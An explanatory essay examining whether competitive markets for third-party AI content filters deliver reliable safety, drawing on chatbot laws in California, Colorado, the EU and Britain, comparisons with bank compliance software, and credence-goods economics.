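# Can competitive markets for third-party AI guardrails deliver reliable safety?

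## How AI guardrails and bank compliance software work, and who buys them

An AI guardrail is software outside a language model that checks the model's inputs, outputs, or both. *EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes guardrails as monitors that assess prompts and responses against a safety policy and block or flag the harmful ones, without necessarily altering the model. Being able to leave the model unchanged probably explains much of their commercial appeal. A company that offers a chatbot to the public (the deployer) has often built it on someone else's model and can't easily retrain it. It can still filter the model's inputs and outputs, and it can buy the filters from an outside company (the vendor).

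Laws increasingly hold the deployer responsible for harmful output. The regulator can punish the deployer, which chooses and pays for the guardrail, and the vendor is accountable to the deployer through a contract. The people these laws are meant to protect, such as a teenager talking to a companion chatbot, have no part in the purchase and usually no way of knowing which filter is running, or whether one is running at all.

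So the deployer needs a product that will satisfy the regulator, while the public needs one that works. A single product might do both, but it is unclear whether competition between vendors pushes the market toward that product or toward the cheapest convincing proof that a filter is in place.

There is little direct evidence on whether competitive markets for AI guardrails can deliver reliable safety, because these markets are only a few years old. Banking is the natural place to look for a longer record, since banks have been in a similar position for decades. The law requires them to look out for money laundering and for people under sanctions, and they buy much of the software for this from competing vendors. Public authorities have inspected banks, tested their systems and fined them.

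### One chatbot message

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a friend died by suicide last month, that they now have thoughts of self-harm, and that they want advice.

AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the order of checks in Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud business offers language models to other companies. The deployer first sets up policies, such as filters for harmful content and lists of forbidden topics and words. The guardrail checks the user's message against all of them in parallel, to save time. If the message fails a check, the user sees a stock message that the deployer wrote, and the system discards whatever the model was producing. If the message passes, the model answers and the guardrail checks the answer. It can replace a bad answer with another stock message or, if the problem is personal data, mask that data. An answer that passes goes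 to the application unchanged.

Agents, meaning AI systems that operate other software, need more checkpoints than this. Microsoft offers two more in preview, one for the instruction an agent is about to send to a tool and one for the tool's response.

Behind most of these checks is a classifier, a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort text into categories. Products differ a good deal in what they do with its verdict. The moderation service of OpenAI returns an overall flag, a yes or no for each of 13 categories, and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. Self-harm alone takes up three of the 13: content that promotes or depicts it, content that gives instructions for it, and statements by people who say they are harming themselves or intend to. The service doesn't block anything. OpenAI tells deployers to treat the scores as signals for a policy of their own, and to look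 at them before showing the answer to the user. (If the deployer streams the answer onto the screen as the model writes it, the scores arrive only once the whole answer exists, which is a bit late.)

Someone therefore has to choose a threshold, the score above which the guardrail acts. Every guardrail has one, even where the customer sees only a menu with a few settings. The same label can mean different things in different products. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines "high" filter strength as the strictest setting, which blocks content even when the classifier has only low confidence that it is harmful. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes a "high" threshold in Google's rival product as the lenient end, which picks out only the content about which the classifier is most confident. Microsoft's levels instead grade how severe the content is,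 from safe through low and medium to high, and the default setting filters medium and above.

Microsoft's example of "low" severity self-harm text is a plea for help nearly identical to the message about the friend's suicide, so by default such a message passes the filter and the model answers it. That is sensible if the filter is meant to stop harmful text, because a person asking for help isn't producing any and a stock refusal would be a poor reply. But some chatbot laws require deployers to notice when a user might be in danger, and a deployer relying on the filter for that needs a different setting or a category more like OpenAI's for stated intent.

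A deployer can also have a filter running that doesn't stop anything. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists a "detect" mode alongside blocking and masking, in which the guardrail reports what it finds but takes no action. This mode lets deployers test settings before they affect real users, but a guardrail left in it keeps running and producing records while letting everything through.

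The software also changes after customers deploy it. AWS periodically updates the models behind its filters, applies the updates automatically, and recommends that customers keep testing. OpenAI likewise plans to keep upgrading its classifier and warns that policies that rely on particular scores may need recalibration. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in eight languages, says that quality may vary in others, and advises customers to run their own tests in all cases. All three companies thus leave customers to find out whether the filters work in their own products.

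### Who sells guardrails

A deployer can get a guardrail from the company that developed its model, from the cloud provider that hosts it, or from an independent vendor. OpenAI, a developer, offers its moderation service for free. Microsoft, a cloud provider, turns its filters on by default for the OpenAI models it hosts (except Whisper, a speech model), so a deployer there may have a guardrail without having looked for one. AWS, another cloud provider, charges for each policy the customer turns on, so each additional check adds a small recurring cost, but the customer doesn't pay to run the model when a prompt is blocked.

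These categories overlap. Google develops models and runs a cloud, and Google Cloud's *Model Armor* advertises the filter for use with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models too, on any infrastructure. Anyone can also download certain guardrails, such as IBM's Granite Guardian models. IBM publishes them under an open licence and designed them to run alongside any language model, according to IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*. A deployer that downloads such a guardrail pays no licence fee but has to run it itself.

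Large companies make most of the well-known guardrails. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 guardrails, 15 of them from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon. (Two of the researchers work at Virtue AI, an AI security company.) Many commercial services, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, didn't provide a score or confidence value, so the researchers could record only whether the service had flagged each item. A buyer testing these services would have the same problem, and couldn't tell how close a wrong decision was to the threshold or how a slightly different threshold would have changed the results.

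The independent vendors are mostly young companies, and larger ones have been buying them quickly. Security firms have been the busiest buyers:

- Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, in a deal that earlier estimates put at $650–700 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Palo Alto Networks to Acquire AI Security Firm Protect AI*.
- Snyk, which sells security tools to software developers, bought Invariant Labs, the maker of a guardrail layer for models and agents, as reported in Tech.eu's *Snyk acquires AI security pioneer Invariant Labs for a new era* (2025).
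- CrowdStrike agreed to buy Pangea, as reported in Enterprise AI World's *CrowdStrike to Acquire Pangea to Secure Enterprise AI Development and Usage*, and in November 2026 announced two more purchases, Fiddler AI and Dreadnode. Fiddler filters prompts and outputs, while Dreadnode runs simulated attacks. Deutscher (2026), in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*, passes on a Wall Street Journal figure for the pair and adds that Fiddler probably accounts for about four-fifths of it.

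Software platforms have also bought guardrail makers. Red Hat announced its purchase of Chatterbox Labs in December 2025, and Anaconda acquired Enkrypt AI in August 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in March 2026 to buy Promptfoo, a startup whose product finds security problems in AI models during development. In perhaps the oddest case, the buyer was a deployer. Harvey (2026), which sells AI to law firms, bought Guardrails AI, whose open-source framework has more than 250,000 downloads a month, and put the team to work on Harvey's own products.

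Investors are still funding separate companies, so these deals don't show that competition is disappearing. *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* (Arghire, 2026) reports one such investment, made in September 2026. But the deals do mean that many deployers will get a guardrail as one component of a security suite or development platform. Customers who choose a suite for other reasons haven't really compared its filter with the alternatives.

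Sellers advertise records and proof as well as blocking. Red Hat describes Chatterbox's product as a way for organisations to validate that their models are safe and "compliant with global regulations". CrowdStrike's press release, *CrowdStrike to Acquire Fiddler to Deliver Agent Observability for AI Trust* (2026), promises customers that they can see what each agent did and "prove it stayed within its task". This doesn't mean the blocking is poor, and a regulator would want good records anyway. Sellers also advertise speed. IBM Research calls it one of the decisive factors in whether a guardrail succeeds, and Fiddler says its filter adds less than 80 milliseconds to a request. A buyer can check that claim in an afternoon, but measuring how much harmful content gets through takes much longer.

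### One bank payment

Suppose a furniture importer sends €18,000 to a new supplier abroad. Before the money leaves, the bank's sanctions screening software compares the names in the payment (the importer, the supplier and the banks in between) with government lists of sanctioned people and entities. Exact matching would miss variant spellings, transliterations and typing errors, so the software computes how similar two names are and raises an alert when the similarity passes a threshold. The payment then waits while an analyst compares other details, such as an address, a date of birth or a company registration number. If the similar names belong to different people or companies, the analyst releases the payment. If the match is real, the bank has to refuse the payment or freeze the money, and normally has to report the match to the sanctions authority.

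Transaction monitoring usually happens afterwards, often overnight. The software checks behaviour more than names, searching the account's activity for patterns that suggest money laundering. A typical rule flags several cash deposits just below the amount at which the bank must report cash, followed by a transfer abroad. Another flags a sharp break with the customer's own history, which the importer might trigger simply by finding a bigger supplier.

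When this software raises an alert, an analyst reads the account history and either closes the alert or passes it to an investigator, who may ask the importer for invoices. If the payments still make no sense, a compliance officer decides whether to file a suspicious activity report with the national authority, which is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network in the United States and the National Crime Agency in Britain. The bank doesn't have to prove a crime to file a report, and it generally may not tell the customer about the report.

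Banks commonly buy cleaned and merged sanctions lists, name-matching software, and monitoring software that comes with a library of ready-made rules. Some also hire outside firms to work through alerts. The bank still has the legal duty and decides whether to report, so it corresponds to the deployer in the AI case, and its supervisor (the authority that checks whether it complies) corresponds to the AI regulator.

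Bank compliance software sends its alerts to a person, who can correct its mistakes. A chatbot has to reply within seconds, so the guardrail's verdict normally decides what the user sees, though the deployer can send flagged messages to human reviewers later. A false alarm about a lawful customer therefore mostly takes up an analyst's time and delays a payment, while a false alarm about a harmless question usually means the user is refused an answer.

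### Counting the errors

Both kinds of software make the same two mistakes. They can raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless message or a lawful customer or payment, or they can miss a harmful message or an illicit customer or payment and let it through. The table shows how a hypothetical filter handles 100 messages, 10 of which are harmful.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
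| Harmful | 8 | 2 (misses) | 10 |
| Harmless | 9 (false alarms) | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all messages that are harmful, here 10 in 100, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are actually harmful, here 8 of 17, or about 47%. Kang and colleagues report two other measures that are common in guardrail tests. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the filter catches (8 of 10, or 80%), and the false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags (9 of 90, or 10%). The false positive rate is easy to confuse with precision. This filter flags only 10% of harmless messages, but more than half of its flags are wrong because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones nine to one.

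Lowering the threshold makes the filter flag more messages. It might then catch 9 of the 10 harmful messages but also flag 18 harmless ones, so misses would fall from two to one and precision would drop to a third. Raising the threshold does the reverse. The right setting depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and the deployer, its users and the regulator may each weigh that differently.

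In ordinary use, nobody has the whole table. The deployer can review the 17 flagged messages and count the false alarms, and annoyed users will report some of them. The two misses are among the 83 messages the filter let through. To find them, somebody has to read a sample of those messages, or deliberately send harmful ones and check whether the filter flags them. A bank has the same problem finding the launderers its software missed.

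## What the law asks of deployers, and whether a bought filter can satisfy it

A deployer cannot comply with California's or Colorado's chatbot laws simply by buying a filter, but a filter vendor can supply much of what both states require. How much the vendor can supply depends on the type of duty. A law can require the deployer to have a particular control or protocol, to carry out and document a process, or to achieve a result by whatever means.

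California has two laws on companion chatbots, SB 243 from 2025 and SB 1119 from 2026, and between them they contain all three types. Both laws define a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. Bots used only for customer service don't count, so many companies that buy guardrails have no duties under these laws. The duties fall on the "operator", the person or company that makes the chatbot available to users in the state. A vendor that only sells the operator a filter isn't an operator.

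### Having a protocol

SB 243 mainly requires chatbot operators to have a protocol. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025), an operator can't let its chatbot engage with users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notification that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website.

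A deployer that has bought a self-harm filter can show the contract, the settings, a log of what the filter blocked and a web page describing all this. It would be in breach without the web page. It would probably also be in breach if the filter checked only the chatbot's answers, because the crisis referral depends on what the user writes. Microsoft's default setting lets through a message like the earlier one about a friend's suicide, so a deployer that relied on that filter alone would send the user no referral.

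The law is less clear when a deployer has a proper protocol but its filter misses one message. The wording suggests that a single miss isn't a breach, since the duty is to maintain a protocol, not to catch every message. A plaintiff could reply that a deployer doesn't "maintain" a protocol if it fails to produce referrals when users need them. Courts will have to decide how many such failures amount to a breach.

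From July 2027, operators must also send an annual report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. The report must describe their protocols and give the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. A low number might mean that few users were in distress, or that the filter missed most of those who were. Operators must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the law doesn't define these methods or require an estimate of how many cases the filter misses. Legislators removed a requirement for regular independent audits before the bill passed.

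### Documenting a process

Audits came back a year later in SB 1119, whose official short name is Adam's Law. It became law on September 10, 2026, and most of its duties start on July 1, 2027. (It also deletes SB 243's special protections for known minors, such as a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. The deletion appears to take effect in January 2027, six months before the replacements.)

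The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires an operator to carry out a risk assessment before offering children a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment must summarise the results of any evaluation of each "covered harm". These harms include foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. The operator must also describe its methods and cite the public benchmarks it consulted. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify running no other evaluations.

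An operator could attach a vendor's benchmark results to this assessment, with a paragraph explaining why they are enough. But an operator that never wrote an assessment would be in breach however good its filter was, and so would one whose assessment covered self-harm but ignored privacy.

The operator must then take and document measures that "reasonably mitigate" any risk to children that the assessment identified. This gives operators an incentive to look less hard, because they only have to mitigate the risks they find. A prosecutor could still argue that a thin assessment isn't the "comprehensive" one the law requires.

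Buying a filter also makes it harder for an operator to know when a new risk assessment is due. Under SB 1119, any update that materially changes a chatbot's functionality or performance is a substantial modification. At least one vendor, AWS, automatically updates the models behind its filters. If an update made a filter significantly worse at catching self-harm content, the chatbot's performance would arguably have changed, and the operator would have to do a new risk assessment for a change it didn't make and might not have noticed.

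### Achieving a result

SB 1119 comes closest to requiring results where a software setting can guarantee them. By default, it limits a child to one hour per session and two hours per day with an operator's chatbots, and only a parent can change these limits. It also bars operators from selling personal information that the chatbot gathers from children, and from using personal information about a child from a chat to target ads at that child. Operators may still show age-appropriate ads that match an interest in goods or services the child expressed in the same session. A content filter has almost nothing to do with these rules, so an operator that breaks one can't use its filter as a defense.

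The law is less strict about the chatbot's output, requiring operators to take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour towards children. Encouraging self-harm and engaging in sexual content are familiar filter categories, but the list also covers simulated romantic interest, claims to be sentient, disproportionate flattery and discouraging a child from taking breaks. Microsoft's standard text categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) match only a few of the 14, so a deployer that bought this filter would need custom rules or another product for the rest. Flattery looks especially hard to filter one message at a time, since a single compliment is usually harmless.

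A miss isn't automatically a breach of this duty either. The deployer could show that it bought a filter suited to the listed behaviours, tested it and chose a sensible threshold. Its position would be much weaker if it had found many misses in its own tests and done nothing, or if it had left the filter in a mode that only records what it finds.

Legislators considered a draft that required operators to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk of a covered harm to a minor" (CalMatters, 2026). Under that draft, an operator with a reputable filter and complete paperwork could still have been liable if its chatbot was too dangerous. The final law has no such general duty, so a prosecutor has to identify a more specific requirement that the operator failed to meet.

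### Who audits the deployer, and who reads the report

Independent audits could reveal whether the measures work. Under SB 1119, an operator must have one by January 1, 2029, or before its chatbot's first public release if that is later, and then every two years. It also needs an audit before substantially modifying the chatbot if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. Operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year are exempt until 2032. Smaller companies are probably more likely to buy a filter than to build one, so the early audits may miss many of the guardrail vendors' customers.

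The statute contains two versions of the audit section. The shorter one applies if a companion bill, AB 1405, takes effect by January 1, 2027. AB 1405 became law on September 9, 2026, and California laws normally take effect at the start of the following year, so the shorter version should apply. Only the longer version requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury and forbids the operator from making payment depend on them. The legislature's digest of SB 1119 still includes the perjury requirement, which could mislead someone who reads only the digest.

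The operator chooses and pays the auditor. Under *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), reasonable payment for an audit isn't by itself a conflict of interest. Auditors must turn down work if they have a financial or other interest that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence, which would probably rule out a fee that depended on the result. They also can't evaluate a control they designed or operated for the client, so a guardrail vendor can't audit its own guardrail for a customer. An early draft barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit.

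These rules apply to registered auditors, but registration isn't required until January 1, 2029, the deadline for the first audits of existing chatbots. Before then, an unregistered firm can apparently carry out an audit. SB 1119 would still require the firm to be an independent third party, but the shorter version of the audit section doesn't define independence.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the governor signed AB 1405 together with SB 813, which sets criteria for designating independent AI verification organisations. OpenAI supported both bills, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared California would create a separate auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing.

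The audit is largely about policies and records. The auditor must report whether the operator "established and adhered to policies and practices" to comply with the law, and gets access to the documentation reasonably necessary to do so. The report must include documentation of the tests that evaluated the operator's safety measures, but SB 1119 doesn't explicitly require the auditor to run new tests or send the chatbot any messages. AB 1405 requires auditors to describe the limits of their work, including material gaps in the evidence. A careful auditor could note there that nobody had measured what the filter misses.

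Few people will read the full report. The operator keeps it and sends the Attorney General a summary, with a responsible officer's statement, not made under penalty of perjury, that the summary is accurate. An earlier draft had the auditor send the full report directly to the Attorney General. The operator also posts a "high-level summary" on its website. The Attorney General can obtain the full report "for cause", with reasonable redactions for trade secrets and privacy, and can use it in enforcement, but it remains confidential. An audit could therefore find that a vendor's filter performed badly without the vendor's other customers ever hearing about it.

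### What a breach costs

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation of SB 1119 and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. If an operator negligently failed to set up a crisis protocol and this affected 10,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $50 million.

A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can also sue for damages over violations of the crisis protocol, the default settings, the measures on chatbot behaviour and some related safeguards. Emotional harm has to amount to serious distress. A missing risk assessment or audit doesn't by itself give a family grounds to sue under SB 1119. An earlier draft allowed punitive damages, but legislators removed them. SB 243 separately lets anyone injured by a violation of its rules recover at least $1,000 per violation.

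A deployer with records showing that it compared several filters, tested the one it bought and adjusted the settings has a decent defense against an accusation of negligence, even if the filter failed. The California laws attach no comparable penalty to false alarms. SB 1119 only permits operators to give children age-appropriate information about subjects such as abuse and bullying, so a deployer whose filter blocks such information hasn't obviously broken any rule.

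### Colorado, the European Union and Britain

In 2024, Colorado passed a broad AI law that would have required companies that build or use "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care and assess the systems' impact every year. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the state repealed the law before it could take effect in June 2026. The replacement, SB 26-189, drops the duty of care and the assessments but keeps requirements for disclosure and record-keeping. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that the new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about consumers, and that it takes effect in January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it.

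A content filter does little to help a company comply with SB 26-189, but the law still affects contracts with vendors. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, it voids contract terms that indemnify a party for its own violations, so a deployer covered by the law can't use such a term to make its vendor pay for the deployer's own breach.

Colorado's chatbot law, HB 26-1263, is a separate statute whose duties begin on January 1, 2027. It applies to publicly accessible AI services that primarily simulate human conversation. The official summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), lists a protocol for prompts about suicide or self-harm. For users the operator knows are minors, it also lists "technically feasible measures" to prevent explicit sexual content and statements that simulate emotional dependence.

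"Technically feasible" might be stricter than California's "reasonable", because a measure can be feasible and still very expensive. The standard might also become stricter as the guardrail market develops. Once several vendors sell a working filter for simulated emotional dependence, an operator without one will find it hard to argue that filtering isn't feasible. Buying the product would then be good evidence of compliance, but the operator would still need the crisis protocol, age estimates and disclosures that the law requires.

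The campaign group Healthier Colorado celebrated the signing under the headline *Colorado Now Has the Strongest Conversational AI Child Safety Law* (2026). Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026) projects that the law will require no additional state spending or staff, and that the Department of Law will collect, review and publish operators' annual reports within its existing budget.

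The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on rules about process. Organisations that use high-risk systems, such as software for hiring, must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, for uses like hiring, to December 2027 at the latest. For an ordinary chatbot, which usually isn't high-risk, the Act mainly requires that people know they are dealing with a machine, and a content filter doesn't help with that.

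Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 comes closer to letting a company comply by installing something. Parliament wrote it mainly for social media and search engines. As passed, it covers a chatbot only in certain cases, such as when users can share its output with one another on the service. A social media service that children are likely to use must have proportionate systems and processes designed to keep them from encountering content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The regulator, Ofcom, recommends measures in its codes of practice, and a company that adopts the measures for a given duty counts as having complied with it. The codes recommend kinds of measures, not particular vendors' products.

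### No minimum detection rate

The two California laws and the EU and British acts set no minimum detection rate, maximum false-alarm rate or test that a filter has to pass, and they name no approved products. The official summary of Colorado's chatbot law doesn't mention any of these either.

There are decent reasons for leaving numbers out. A detection rate means little unless everyone measures it on the same messages, and a fixed public test would give vendors a reason to tune their products to it. But without numbers, two deployers could publish almost identical protocols even if one's filter catches 95% of the messages in which users express suicidal thoughts and the other's catches 60%. The difference might show up in their risk assessments, if they ran a suitable test, but SB 1119 doesn't require them to publish the assessments.

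A statute's wording can't determine which filter a deployer will buy. Some companies will want the better one because they fear lawsuits or care about their users, and others will buy whatever satisfies the paperwork requirements. SB 243's first annual reports aren't due until July 2027, and most operators can wait until the end of 2028 for their first SB 1119 audit, so there is still very little evidence of how deployers behave under these laws.

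## What economic theory predicts when safety is bought to satisfy a rule

The chatbot laws largely leave it to deployers to decide how good a filter to buy, and deployers know much less about a filter's quality than its vendor does. George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* explains how a market like that can go wrong, using the example of second-hand cars. (A lemon is a bad car.)

Suppose half the used cars in a town are good, half are lemons, and only the owners know which is which. Buyers would pay $10,000 for a good car and $4,000 for a lemon. Owners of good cars won't sell for less than $8,000, and owners of lemons would accept $2,000. A buyer who can't tell the cars apart will pay at most the average value, $7,000. At that price the owners of good cars keep them, so only lemons remain on sale, and once buyers realise this they offer at most $4,000. Nobody sells a good car,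 even though buyers value good cars more than their owners do.

A vendor whose filter is better but costs more to run is in the same position as the seller of a good used car. If deployers can't see the difference in quality, they won't pay for it, and the vendor has to cut quality or leave the market. The problem may be worse for guardrails than for cars, because someone who buys a bad car soon finds out and bears the loss, while a deployer may never learn what its filter missed, and most of the harm falls on users.

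### A product the buyer can't judge

Economists call a product a credence good if buyers can't judge its quality well even after using it. Darby and Karni introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Earlier work had distinguished search goods such as clothes, which people can inspect before buying, from experience goods such as wine, which people judge by using them.

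A guardrail has features of all three. The deployer can check the price and the delay before it signs, and it later hears about false alarms from users, but most of the harmful messages that the guardrail misses stay hidden. Vendors competing for this customer therefore have good reason to cut prices, delays and complaints, and much less reason to catch more harmful messages. A vendor can even make its guardrail look better by raising the threshold for flagging a message, which reduces complaints but lets more harmful messages through.

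Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe three ways a seller can exploit such a customer. A mechanic can do too little, so the car still doesn't run (undertreatment), do more than the car needs (overtreatment), or charge for work he never did (overcharging). A guardrail vendor could sell a weak filter, sell checks the deployer doesn't need, or bill for an advanced classifier while running a cheaper one. The weak filter is probably the hardest of these to notice, because its failures are less obvious than a car that won't start.

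In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, the market can keep sellers honest if customers are alike and it is impractical to get a diagnosis from one seller and the repair from another. The customer must also be able to verify what the seller did, or the seller must be liable for an inadequate repair.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested that last condition in a laboratory game with 936 participants. The buyer needed either a cheap or an expensive product and didn't know which. The seller did know, and chose what to provide. The researchers ran 16 versions of the game, with and without each of four features:

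- Liability: the seller had to provide something good enough for the buyer's problem.
- Verifiability: the seller could charge only for what it had actually provided.
- Reputation: buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before.
- Competition: buyers could choose among several sellers.

Theory predicted that either liability or verifiability would be enough. In the game, liability made a large difference, while verifiability made a small one at best. Reputation had little influence. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability, sellers still often provided inadequate products.

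Verifiability roughly corresponds to the logs and certificates that show a deployer the filter it paid for is running. The experiment suggests that such proof does little for quality unless the seller is also held responsible for the result. The game was simple, and a real vendor has more to lose than a participant did. But buyers in the game had an advantage over deployers because they could see from their earnings whether the product had worked.

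Competition works better when buyers can see a product's quality after they buy it. Dulleck and colleagues cite experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran on such products, called experience goods, in which reputation made the market work better and competition improved it further. How well competition works for guardrails therefore depends a lot on whether anyone can show buyers what the guardrails miss.

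### What the buyer pays and what society pays

Suppose a deployer picks the filter with the lowest total cost to itself:

Buyer's cost = P + F + pM

P is the price of the filter, F is what false alarms cost the deployer in complaints and lost users, M is the number of misses, and p is the expected penalty for each miss. If one miss in 100 leads to a $5,000 penalty, p is $50. Society's cost replaces the penalty with h, the harm that each miss does:

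Society's cost = P + F + hM

(The penalty drops out because it only moves money from the deployer to somebody else.)

This example uses invented figures and omits false alarms. Vendor A charges $50,000 a year, and its filter misses 400 harmful outputs. Vendor B charges $120,000, and its filter misses 100. Each miss causes $1,000 of harm but costs the buyer only $50 in expected penalties.

The buyer pays $70,000 with A ($50,000 plus 400 × $50) and $125,000 with B ($120,000 plus 100 × $50), so it chooses A. But A costs society $450,000, compared with $220,000 for B.

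The buyer switches to B once the expected penalty exceeds the difference in price divided by the number of misses avoided, which is $70,000 ÷ 300, or about $233 a miss. That is less than a quarter of the harm, so the law doesn't have to make deployers pay for all the damage before they buy the better filter. With penalties of $5,000, a regulator would have to find and punish about one miss in 21 instead of one in 100. (Much heavier penalties have costs of their own, since they can lead firms to flag and report too much.)

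This assumes that the deployer knows how many outputs each filter misses. If it believes that both miss 250, A looks $70,000 cheaper however high the penalty is. The deployer would learn the difference only slowly from experience. If one miss in 100 leads to a penalty, a deployer using A pays about four penalties a year and a deployer using B pays about one, and neither sees the other's count. Higher penalties therefore won't help deployers choose between the filters without better information about misses, which itself won't help much if deployers have little to gain from acting on it.

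Records can also reduce the expected penalty without reducing the number of misses. Suppose A's customers could show a court such thorough documentation that the expected penalty fell from $50 to $25 a miss. At 400 misses a year, this would save the buyer $10,000 a year in expected penalties. Halving the misses to 200 would save the buyer the same amount, but it would also spare users $200,000 of harm. If the documentation costs less to produce than the reduction in misses, a vendor will sensibly work on the documentation first, which may be part of why sellers of guardrails advertise proof of compliance so heavily.

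Now suppose the law only requires the deployer to have a filter, of any quality, and doesn't penalize the deployer for harmful outputs the filter misses. Without a filter, the chatbot would produce 2,000 harmful outputs a year. Vendor C offers a crude filter for $20,000 that misses 1,500 of them.

| | Price | Misses | Buyer's cost at $50 a miss | Buyer's cost if any filter will do | Society's cost |
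|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | $0 | 2,000 | $100,000 | Not allowed | $2,000,000 |
| Vendor C | $20,000 | 1,500 | $95,000 | $20,000 | $1,520,000 |
| Vendor A | $50,000 | 400 | $70,000 | $50,000 | $450,000 |
| Vendor B | $120,000 | 100 | $125,000 | $120,000 | $220,000 |

A buyer facing a $50 penalty for each miss would never choose C, but a buyer who can satisfy the rule with any filter will. Society's cost is then more than three times what it would be with A, and the next vendor to enter the market has an incentive to offer something cheaper and cruder than C. The rule still does some good, because C's filter prevents 500 harmful outputs for $20,000, which is good value compared with having no filter.

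Real laws fall somewhere in between. A California deployer that has a protocol and good records can still be sued over its failures, so its expected penalty for a miss is above zero, but nobody knows yet whether it is closer to $5 or $500.

### The case for competition

Prices are fixed in the example, but competition might change them. If a rival vendor could offer a filter as good as B's for less than $65,000, the deployer would choose it over A's even at $50 a miss. This is quite plausible in software, because a vendor can sell a better classifier to many customers once it has been developed. Competition could then spread good filters without a change in the law.

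Vendors also have reputations to protect. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself and newspapers name the company that supplied the filter, that company may lose many customers at once. The weak effect of reputation in Dulleck and colleagues' experiment doesn't rule this out, because buyers there knew only about their own dealings with a seller. But someone has to trace the failure to the filter and make it public. One spectacular miss probably hurts a vendor's reputation more than hundreds of ordinary ones.

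Expert buyers, such as large technology companies, can send thousands of harmful test messages through each filter before choosing one. Such expertise seems to protect customers in other markets. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. If a vendor sells everyone the same classifier, the experts' tests also benefit small deployers. These tests help small deployers less if they use default settings that an expert would have changed, or if the experts leave the market to build their own filters.

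Insurers could compare filters for buyers who aren't experts. An insurer that covers many deployers against lawsuits can see which filters are associated with more claims and charge less to customers who use better ones. But an insurer cares only about losses it has to pay for. In the example, B's filter would save it 300 × $50, or $15,000 a year, so it could offer a discount of roughly that much at most, but the filter costs $70,000 more. Insurance would help with the information problem but wouldn't raise the low penalty.

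Published test results have a similar limit, though they would help far more people. If a trusted tester announced that A misses 400 outputs and B misses 100, every deployer, journalist, parent and court could know it. A deployer that still chose A might then find it harder to argue that its measures were reasonable, which would raise its expected penalty. The tester would have to keep its test messages secret or change them often so that vendors couldn't tune their filters to them.

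### Licensed private regulators

A more ambitious proposal, from Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023), is to redesign the market so that companies can't buy leniency. Governments would require AI companies to buy regulatory services from competing private regulators. (Clark works at Anthropic, which would be among the companies regulated.) A private regulator could write rules, monitor compliance and impose fines, or develop software that controls a company's systems directly. Governments would set the outcomes, license the regulators and withdraw the licence of any regulator that didn't achieve them.

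Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency, not on how well they achieve the public goal, because the licence sets the level they must reach. In the example, the government might license only vendors whose filters miss no more than 150 outputs. A would have to improve or leave the market, and B would have to compete on price with other vendors that met the limit. The deployer could then keep choosing the cheapest product without doing much damage.

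Hadfield and Clark favour this design partly because they think governments can't hire enough engineers to write detailed technical rules, while markets can attract engineers and investment. Deciding how many false alarms to accept to prevent one miss is also a value judgement, and they think it is undemocratic for companies or industry standards bodies to make such judgements for everybody.

The proposal depends on several conditions:

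- The government can measure the outcome, either as a number or against a principle that experts apply.
- It has enough money and technical staff to oversee the regulators, and a real willingness to withdraw licences.
- The industry is big enough to support several regulators, and companies can switch between them fairly easily.
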